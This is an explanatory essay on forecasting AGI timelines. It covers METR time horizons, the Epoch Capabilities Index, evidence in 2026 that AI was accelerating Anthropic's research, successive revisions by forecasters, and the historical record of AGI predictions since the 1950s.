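Equal proportional increases in an AI's time horizon are not equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. So the rate of AI improvement can change even while the doubling time stays steady.

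METR also keeps running out of hard tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. Within weeks, the tasks were nearly too easy to measure Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which is why its 12-hour estimate had such a wide range. According to Planned Obsolescence, METR also often had to guess how long the longest tasks would take a person. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

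### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into one scale. It assigns each model a capability, *C*, and each test a difficulty, *D*, and a steepness, *a*. It assumes that the model's score on the test will be close to

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the scores together. Epoch AI can then compare two models that never took the same test, if other models' scores link the tests they did take.

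Epoch AI chose an arbitrary scale for its index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The 20-point gap doesn't translate directly into hours or percentages, so the index is useful mainly for judging the pace of progress.

Models can approach the maximum score on the tests behind this index too. According to the formula, going from 98% to 99% on a test takes about 18 times as much extra capability as going from 50% to 51%. If a model has nearly perfect scores on most of its tests, a few flawed questions can therefore shift its place on the index a lot. Any bias in the tests also carries over to the index, and most tests have clear goals and answers that a computer can check.

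Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) shows a good way to look for a change in the pace of AI progress. In April 2026 it fitted several curves to each of four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the measures, including the index, showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by models that reason at length before answering.

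### Why a release on the trend is little news

A forecast based on a trend already accounts for new systems that continue the trend. If horizons double every four months, a model that comes out three months after the last one should have a horizon about 1.7 times as long. Someone who expected this has little reason to change her forecast when it happens, even if the new model is the best in the world.

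A forecaster who doubted the trend has more reason to revise their forecast after an on-trend release than one who expected the trend to continue. Suppose two forecasters agree that AGI within ten years has a 60% chance if the trend continues and a 10% chance if it is about to level off. They also agree that a new on-trend model is three times as likely to appear if the trend is continuing.

| | Chance that the trend continues | AGI within ten years |
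|---|---|---|
| Believer, before | 90% | 55% |
| Believer, after | 96% | 58% |
| Doubter, before | 30% | 25% |
| Doubter, after | 56% | 38% |

The same release moves the believer by three points and the doubter by 13.

A release above the trend also changes the estimated doubling time less than it seems to. For example, eight models might be released three months apart, with the first seven exactly on a trend in which the horizon doubles every four months. If the eighth has twice the horizon expected from that trend, a line fitted to all eight has a doubling time of 3.6 months. The last two models alone give 1.7 months.

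### GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many commentators called it a flop. METR put its time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, which was roughly on trend. Yet that same month, Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research forecasts discussed earlier, pushed back his forecasts of when AI would be able to fully automate AI research and development.

| Full automation by | Greenblatt at the start of 2025 | Greenblatt in August 2025 |
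|---|---|---|
| Start of 2029 | 25% | about 15% |
| Start of 2033 | 50% | 45% |

In odds, the first change is a likelihood ratio of about 0.53 and the second about 0.82.

Greenblatt's revision is consistent with the rule about trends, because he hadn't simply expected the trend to continue. He had thought it quite plausible that larger training runs would push the horizon to eight hours by then. Horizons doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024, but he had expected slightly faster growth. The year's results also made an imminent stall in progress less likely, which he saw as a reason to raise his 2033 figure, but he gave more weight to the absence of the jump to eight hours.

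One writer judged most of a year's AI releases, including several very large training runs. A reader asked if he was reading too much into one of them, GPT-5, since OpenAI might have designed it to be cheap to run rather than as powerful as possible. That would be a good objection if GPT-5 had been his only evidence.

His forecast of the pace soon looked too slow. He expected horizons to double about every 170 days, which would have raised GPT-5's horizon to just under five hours by February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was 12 hours, although METR had revised its tasks in the meantime. Redwood Research reported that he later raised his probability for the end of 2028 back to a bit below 30%.

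Claude Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025, three months after Greenblatt's revision, and changed many people's minds about AI, including Karpathy's view of coding agents. According to *The Autonomous Frontier*, METR estimated its time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, and the doubling since GPT-5 was the fastest METR had recorded. But if the time horizon had doubled every four months from GPT-5 onward, it would have reached about 4 hours 15 minutes by then, and if it had doubled every seven months, 3 hours 15 minutes. METR's range for Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to over 20, which was too wide to show whether the pace was normal or very fast.

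Opinion moved much further than the measured trend, probably because agents had become reliable enough to be worth using. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, note that by early February, nine months after its release, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was earning revenue at an annual rate of more than $2.5 billion. Opus 4.5 would have taught a forecaster who had followed the trend little about how fast AI was improving, but it may have shown her that AI becomes useful at a shorter horizon than she had thought.

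### The jump at Claude Mythos

Anthropic's next big model, Claude Mythos Preview, was clearly above the trend. Anthropic calculates AECI, its own version of the Epoch index that includes models it hasn't released. On that index, a line through eight of its earlier leading models rose by 13.6 points a year. In April 2026, Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend.

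It was much harder to tell whether the pace had changed. Progress on the index became 1.86 times as fast if the new trend starts at Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as fast if it starts at Opus 4.6, which was released only two months before Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model than Mythos Preview, then came out and scored only one point above the old trend line.

Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos was a single data point. Anthropic might have trained it with an unusually large amount of computing power, and couldn't keep increasing that amount at the same rate. In that case, later leading models should have stayed about six points above the old trend line. If the rate of progress had instead roughly doubled in October 2025, from 15 points a year to 29, the best models should have been about seven points above the line in April 2026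 and 14 above it by October. It was nearly impossible to distinguish the two explanations when Mythos appeared, but easy six months later.

The later results suggest a real change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the released models' scores alone could still fit a single jump at Mythos, but the unreleased models' scores rule this out. (RSI, recursive self-improvement, means AI building better AI.) There may have been both a jump and a change of pace. A LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the scores and found that they also fit a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times as steep as before.

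Forecasters can also look for acceleration by estimating how much faster AI makes the people who build it. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic staff estimated on average that AI sped up coding about fourfold. Greenblatt estimated a 1.7-fold speedup for AI research work as a whole.

Even a large gain of this kind speeds up AI progress much less than one might expect. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training, and faster researchers improve only the algorithms. They also need computing power to test their ideas. In her simple model, making researchers nine times as fast makes algorithms improve only three times as fast, because the effect is the square root of the speed-up. If algorithms normally account for a share *s* of progress and researchers become *L* times as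 fast, the overall pace is multiplied by

(1 − *s*) + *s*√*L*.

Cotra's figures imply that *s* is between a half and two thirds.

| Researchers' speed-up | Overall pace of AI progress |
|---|---|
| 1.7 times (Greenblatt's estimate) | 1.15–1.2 times |
| 4 times (Anthropic's staff in April) | 1.5–1.7 times |
| 9 times | 2–2.3 times |

Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, which fits the first row. If he had believed the gain was fourfold, that would have meant AI was already substantially accelerating its own development. Cotra adds that ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so after some months, keeping progress at double its old pace takes an even larger speed-up, which she guesses is about tenfold.

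### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions. In its *AI 2027* scenario, AI takes over coding in early 2027. During 2025, the group moved its dates later, and at the start of 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would keep over its human programmers if it had to choose, was late 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) then estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

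| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo's April revision drew on both a trend and his impression of one model. He shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four because of METR's new set of tasks and several new models. Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at the new pace. So perhaps a third of his 18-month revision came from his impression of a single system, and the rest from the trend.

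In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines hadn't changed much, though Kokotajlo's median had come forward by more than half a year. Their method changed more. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, so they preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The extra speed therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. This simple extrapolation put the Automated Coder in May 2028.

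Forecasts based on programmers' speed, time horizons and revenue gave similar dates, which the group found encouraging. But the same three people chose the numbers for all three methods, and they admitted they might have leaned towards their existing views.

### The revision of November 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR's staff spent 11 weeks working with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

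Most of the published evidence comes from the AECI index. *前OpenAI研究员改口* ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune", 2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the yearly gain on the index rose from about 15 points to 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the ratio of the new rate to the old at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

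Five days later, Lifland and colleagues published a new forecast. They took METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. Progress was roughly 90% faster than before, and 80% of that increase is 72%. When they had last run their model, less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive. In the terms used earlier, that is at least 4.6 bits of surprise.

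The group's model simulates many futures, each with different values for uncertain inputs such as how quickly AI's research judgement improves. To use METR's result, the group kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In those futures, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher, which could replace a company's human researchers, was February 2027. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates became later.

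It compared this result with simpler extrapolations.

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The full model, keeping only futures that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that each further index point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's record of how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
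| Extending researchers' reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

Since August, Kokotajlo had given the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The whole group now thought it would likely arrive in 2027. The dates in the table draw heavily on the same information about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Filtering simulated futures is a form of Bayes' rule, and it has a weakness when the evidence is uncertain. Imagine 1,000 simulated futures that fall into three groups:

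| Speed-up from AI in November 2026 | Futures | With a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Chance that METR's figures would imply about 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1.7 or more | 30 | 20 | 40% |
| 1.3 to 1.7 | 170 | 50 | 10% |
| Less than 1.3 | 800 | 30 | 1% |

Before METR's report, the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. If the forecaster treats 1.7 as exact and keeps only the first group, the chance becomes 20 in 30, or 67%. If she keeps every future and weights each by how likely METR's figures would be in it, the chance becomes 36%. That is still a big rise from 10%, but it is only about half of 67%, because a moderate acceleration that METR overestimated is also a likely explanation for the figures.

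A model that gave the evidence less than a 4% chance may be wrong, and then the few futures left after filtering may be wrong as well. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in their model but reached no firm conclusion.

### Arguments over the November forecast

METR studied only Anthropic, and when it included models from all developers, progress was only 1.4 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. If 1.4 is right and AI's share is still 80%, AI is speeding up progress by only about 1.3 times, the top of the range Greenblatt had expected. But only one company needs to build the first Superhuman AI Researcher, so a real acceleration at Anthropic would matter even if the rest of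 the industry hadn't sped up.

Outsiders can't check much of the evidence. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that its full case is stronger than the published one. But METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A reader therefore has to judge how much to trust METR. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free access to their models. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration, which makes its conclusion more credible. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this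 investigation, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

Mowshowitz made only a minor revision. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate that its progress was at least 1.5 times as fast, and he had already taken such evidence into account. He argued that anyone who needed a major revision was probably right to make it, but had made a mistake earlier. Readers who had revised their forecasts after Anthropic's estimate should have revised them less after METR's, since both estimates rest largely on the same company's data.

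Researchers' reports about their own productivity are weaker evidence. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work. The typical answer was 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew that people in past studies had overestimated the benefit. The same month, METR (2026) dismissed an earlier Anthropic staff survey as "little evidence" about risk, citing its small sample and how it framed the questions. An earlier METR experiment had measured gains of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thinks those figures are too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

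The AI Futures Project partly answers this by noting that if people always exaggerate by the same amount, their reports can still show how fast the benefit is growing. The coding benefit that Anthropic employees reported rose from 1.25 times to four times in seven months. The main estimate of acceleration also comes from test scores rather than surveys. The survey-based extrapolation in the table gives the latest date, so dropping it would make the forecast earlier.

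The most serious objection is that tidy tests differ from messy work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data that OpenAI and Google published about AI's performance on their internal work. At 80% reliability, his ratios imply task lengths of only about 12 minutes for OpenAI's models and nine for Google's. Estimates based on the Epoch index were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest.

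Naam lists three replies from critics: that the index is a poor basis for estimating time horizons, that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. The last can matter a lot. Suppose 15% of a company's tasks are impossible, perhaps because the instructions leave something out. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, a model then has to succeed at 94% of the others. For the imaginary model with an eight-hour horizon, this cuts the task length at which it reaches 80% from two hours to 30 minutes. That is a fourfold reduction, far smaller than Naam's factor of 33.

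Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, had earlier estimated a much smaller gap. In his estimate, horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were only two or three times shorter than on METR's tests, and the gap wasn't growing quickly. His figures and Naam's can't both describe the same kind of work, and the difference may depend on which tasks the companies counted.

METR's update of 20 November, ten days after the forecast, further supported the objection. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

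These results hardly affect the evidence that Anthropic has sped up, since AI could speed it up by taking over coding and other well-defined work. They matter more for the date of the Superhuman AI Researcher, which also has to decide what is worth researching. A forecaster could reasonably accept METR's finding and move her date for automated coding much earlier, while giving the Superhuman AI Researcher less than a 50% chance of arriving in 2027.

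### When one system should count for more

A trend can show only what its tests measure. METR's tasks are separate from one another, so longer time horizons don't show whether a model could learn a job over several months as a new employee does. A forecaster who thinks AGI needs that ability can learn little about it from any number of on-trend releases, but a single system that has it could change her forecast a great deal.

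Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI by 2035 requires both enough improvement in AI's general ability and a way to make AI learn on the job. She gives the first a 70% chance and the second an independent 40% chance, so her forecast is 0.7 × 0.4 = 28%. A release that fits the existing trend might raise the 70% to 73%, and her forecast to 29%. If a company instead demonstrates a system that learns on the job, the 40% might rise to 95%, and her forecast to 67%.

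As with test results, the forecaster has to name the obstacle and decide what would count as overcoming it before the system appears. She should also consider whether AI needs to overcome it at all. Coding agents became useful without learning on the job, so AI may get around the other obstacles on her list too. That possibility is a reason to raise the forecast even without a breakthrough.

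## What is the record of predictions that AGI was near?

Researchers, futurists and company leaders have predicted AGI since the 1950s, and no prediction has clearly come true by its deadline. Sceptics often use this record to dismiss new forecasts, but the original texts are often vaguer or more cautious than the versions people quote, and only some were responses to a new system.

### The first AI programs

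On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He had written the speech with Allen Newell, another founder of AI research, and it appeared in print as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that within ten years:

- a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing;
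- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a computer would write music that critics considered beautiful;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements.

They also expected machines to handle the whole range of human problems "in a visible future", but gave no date for that.

A few early programs prompted the speech. One, which Simon and Newell had helped to write, found proofs of theorems. Others played checkers, told the letters O and A apart, designed small electric motors or composed music. Simon warned the audience that successful examples were "still very few".

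Simon's prediction about chess took 40 years to come true instead of ten, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 clearly fulfils his prediction about a theorem, though earlier results might also count. In an email exchange with Rapaport (1998), Simon called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

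Some people objected at the time. The mathematician Richard Bellman advised forecasters to "Never make negative predictions" in *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a chess expert who had read about the program behind the chess prediction and laughed, "because I knew too much about chess". Judging how far a program was from the world title required knowledge of both chess and computers.

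By 1958, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had trained the perceptron, a simple neural network running on an IBM 704 computer, to recognise patterns. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* recalls that the New York Times announced it as the embryo of a computer that would learn to read and become wiser. Rosenblatt said it would be possible to build brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line and were "conscious of their existence". He gave no deadline, so nobody can score his prediction. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that many old long-range forecasts are too imprecise to judge.

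### Famous quotations in context

In a review for the funder Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original versions of many AI predictions and found that later writers had exaggerated some of the most famous ones.

Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date this to 1965, when it appeared in a book, but it comes from a 1960 essay, so the deadline was 1980. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep the jobs where machines had the smallest advantage, such as rough manual work and face-to-face service. He was therefore probably not predicting HLMI, which would leave no task that people do better or more cheaply. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, reads the essay as describing a future in which people and machines divide the work.

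Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". He pointed to programs that played games, solved abstract problems and handled some ordinary language. He was predicting something close to AGI, and he was wrong about the timing, since the prediction would have needed about 60 years and a generation is usually 20 to 30.

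A more extreme prediction attributed to Minsky may not be his. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a Life magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quotes him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Other researchers reportedly thought 15 years more realistic. Minsky denied the quotation and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser lists good reasons to distrust the article, which misspells the robot's name (it was Shakey) and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Darrach describes the robot rolling down a corridor and inspecting rooms, but one of its builders said the team had never demonstrated anything for Darrach.

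Minsky later said he had shared his colleague John McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine would take between four and 400 years. Muehlhauser couldn't find that range in any source before the late 1970s, so Minsky may have remembered his earlier views as more cautious than they were.

The statistician I. J. Good made several forecasts, which show how one person's dates changed:

| Year | Good's forecast |
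|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain in about 13 to 30 years, if anyone builds one within a century |
| 1962 | Machines take over the hardest problems of science in 1978 |
| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at all intellectual work, is more likely than not before the century ends |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years |

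Between 1962 and 1970, the central date in his forecasts moved 16 years later, or two years for every year that passed. A median forecast based on Laplace's law would have moved at the same rate.

Good based his forecast on a theory of the brain rather than on a new system. Good (1962) suggested that ordinary programming might not be enough, and that a thinking machine might need a brain-like network that did many things in parallel and learned by reinforcement. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he expected "vast artificial neural circuitry". That is a fair description of today's models, so he was right about the method, but his predicted date was decades too early.

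### How common was the optimism?

Muehlhauser concludes that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that many experts didn't share it even then. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines cleverer than people were "a long way in the future". At a 1961 panel, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs. When Minsky offered to bet on what computers would eventually do, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

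In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated when computers would match adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. AGI had not arrived by 2022, so the nearly three in five who expected it within 50 years were too early, though the rest could still be right.

Muehlhauser also thought he might have believed the optimists himself if he had spent less than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to people like Simon and Minsky. With more than 40 hours, he thought he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He admits he is judging with hindsight, but the sceptical arguments were in print at the time.

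### Expert systems and faster computers

The next boom began around 1980 with expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to one narrow job. One of them, R1, configured customers' orders at Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. In 1981, Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the United States and Britain responded with programmes of their own.

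Muehlhauser thinks that most of the excitement during this boom was about useful, narrow programs, so the boom may not count as another false alarm about AGI. In the collection of predictions he examined, only three individual forecasts of human-level AI date from 1971 to 1992. Researchers were also warning each other about hype, and they began to talk of an "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of the boom.

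The three forecasts, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by David Waltz, rested on trends in computing power rather than on expert systems. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) took the same approach. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, expected greater-than-human intelligence within 30 years. A critic had complained that enthusiasts had been making such claims for 30 years, so Vinge gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He also wrote that he might be wrong, in which case computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s and nothing would ever "wake up".

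Moravec estimated at the time that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who also extrapolated computing trends, has consistently predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. Some people think GPT-4.5 has already done so, though a long test with expert judges would be harder. Vinge's and Kurzweil's deadlines have not passed, so neither forecast has failed yet.

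Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, distinguish problems that can be solved by "grind", meaning enough work and money, from problems that need an insight nobody has had yet. Forecasters can often estimate how long grind will take, but not how long an insight will take, such as the one needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was unsolved when they wrote. A trend in computing power gives a date for AGI only if the remaining work is all grind, and many forecasters never argued that it is.

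### Company leaders

Since 2022, the boldest claims that AGI was near have often come from people who build AI, including de Freitas's "The Game is Over!" after Gato appeared. In *2025 in AI predictions*, the LessWrong writer jessicata collected predictions that gave dates and scored those whose dates had passed.

In 2024, Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year. jessicata judged this mostly false. In 2025 he said that AI smarter than any human at anything might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". It has not arrived, with less than a month of 2026 left. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. jessicata judged this false, though readers argued over what he had meant by 90%. In December 2025, Karpathy switched to leaving about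 80% of his code to agents, which suggests that Amodei was only a few months early for at least some programmers.

Several predictions have not yet reached their deadlines. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI during the current American presidential term, which ends in January 2029, and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028.

Company forecasts can also be too cautious. In 2025, OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028, but one of its models disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026.

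Few of the leaders' statements name a particular system. A social-media commentator made the same mistake as Gato's admirers more clearly. After seeing an AI agent called Manus in 2025, he predicted that with six more months of improvement it would replace half of all white-collar jobs, which did not happen. As jessicata points out, people who expect the most from AI are more likely to publish striking short-term predictions, so a list of such predictions overstates how optimistic the field is.

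### Collections of past predictions

Armstrong and Sotala analysed a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave some kind of date for human-level AI. They reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range.

The experts' predictions often differed by 50 years. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). This fits the old joke that AI is always 20 years away, near enough to be exciting but too far off to check during the forecaster's career. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

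Anyone who gives AGI the same chance of arriving each year will always have a median date equally far off, so a forecast that stays 20 years away isn't necessarily irrational. The similarity between expert and non-expert forecasts is more worrying. Armstrong and Sotala attribute it to a lack of feedback, since people become good at judgements when they soon find out whether they were right, and nobody has had that kind of feedback on AGI forecasts.

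They also found that 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest, and concluded that recent forecasters were probably making the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people predict AI, one in 10 years, one in 20 and one in 30. By the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed. Three of those were for 10 years, two for 20 and only one for 30, even though people made the same predictions each time. Failed predictions will be shorter than average, because fewer of the long ones have had time to fail. If the failed ones look like all the others, the newer predictions must differ from the older ones.

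AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* covers 65 predictions, after excluding duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries. Predictions made before and after 2000 placed AI a very similar number of years ahead, which is some evidence that forecasters weren't learning much from events. The six from before 1980 were more optimistic. All of them fell below the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

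The re-analysis also found that predicted dates varied with who made the prediction. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for people working specifically on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers. Public statements predicted AGI roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people did. Muehlhauser adds that about 70% of the collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, one close-knit circle of futurists, and a single series of interviews. A history built from these predictions therefore mostly reflects the views of people who were unusually keen to talk about AGI.

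### Confident claims that AI would fail

Sceptics have made bad predictions too. In 1961, the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that computers couldn't translate because translation needs intuition. In 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the AI methods of the day, and Muehlhauser found his critique largely correct and impressive in hindsight. But Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant that it was impossible with those methods.

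Some recent claims failed much faster. In 2022, a reader of Barnett and Besiroglu's bet said that no AI would score 90% on the MATH test by 2030 without significant new algorithms. By July 2025, AI systems had reached the gold standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems are far harder than those in MATH. Karpathy estimated that fixing AI agents would take ten years, and within about two months that looked much too long for coding. In 2023, jessicata doubted that AI would be able to handle a certain kind of simple word puzzle by 2025, and she later conceded that she had underestimated it.

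Levermore (2023) judged that text generation and coding had advanced faster than experts surveyed in 2016 expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly. Sceptics have also been right at times. Marcus correctly predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of a set of tasks he had agreed on with another forecaster.

Shannon wrote in 1963 that people are too cautious in their predictions because they extend the past in a straight line, while technology tends to grow exponentially. He said they imagine faster trains when they should be imagining aeroplanes.

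Any tally of failed AGI predictions will make optimists look worse than sceptics, whoever is right, because a prediction that AGI is impossible cannot fail until AGI arrives. A prediction of AGI by a given date, such as 1990, fails as soon as that date passes without it. Armstrong and Sotala's database includes seven predictions for dates after 2100, none of which could have failed yet.

### The argument from past failure

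"They have always said this" can mean that a long time has passed without AGI, or that people who say it is near are unreliable.

Laplace's law gives a number for the first. Seven decades have passed since 1956 without AGI, so the chance of AGI in the next decade is 1/(7 + 2), or 1 in 9. More generally, after *n* periods without success, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* is

*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1).

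The answer depends heavily on what the forecaster counts:

| What she counts | So far | In the next ten years | Chance of AGI in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decades since 1956 | 7 | 1 | 11% |
| Years since 1956 | 70 | 10 | 12% |
| Years since deep learning took off in 2012 | 14 | 10 | 40% |
| Years since the transformer in 2017 | 9 | 10 | 50% |
| Research effort, if the next decade brings as much as all earlier years | 100 units | 100 units | 50% |
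| Research effort, if it brings three times as much | 100 units | 300 units | 75% |

Counting effort rather than years makes some sense, because a year in which a few dozen people worked on AI tested the possibility of AGI much less than a year like 2026. But effort gets less productive as researchers use up the easy ideas, so 75% is probably too high even if spending grows that fast.

Restarting the count of failures with each new method is riskier. A forecaster who did this when the perceptron appeared would have had no failures to count, and would have put the chance of AGI within ten years at 10/11, or 91%. She would have repeated the mistake with each later method. To justify the figures of 40% and 50%, a forecaster needs a separate argument that deep learning differs from earlier methods in a way that matters for AGI.

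We can also use the record to estimate how late a new forecast might be. A computer took four times as long to become chess champion as Simon and Newell had predicted. If Hassabis's forecast of two to three years is off by the same factor, AGI will take eight to twelve years. One example can't establish the factor, but the calculation shows that AGI could be close even if the forecast is badly wrong.

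### False alarms

Defenders of short timelines reply that every predicted date before AGI arrives has to be wrong. If AGI arrives in 2035, all the forecasts for 1980, 1994 and 2025 will have been wrong. The list of failures would therefore look the same today whether AGI is nine or ninety years away. They are right, so a forecaster who has already counted the 70 years without AGI shouldn't lower her forecast again because people wrongly predicted it in those years.

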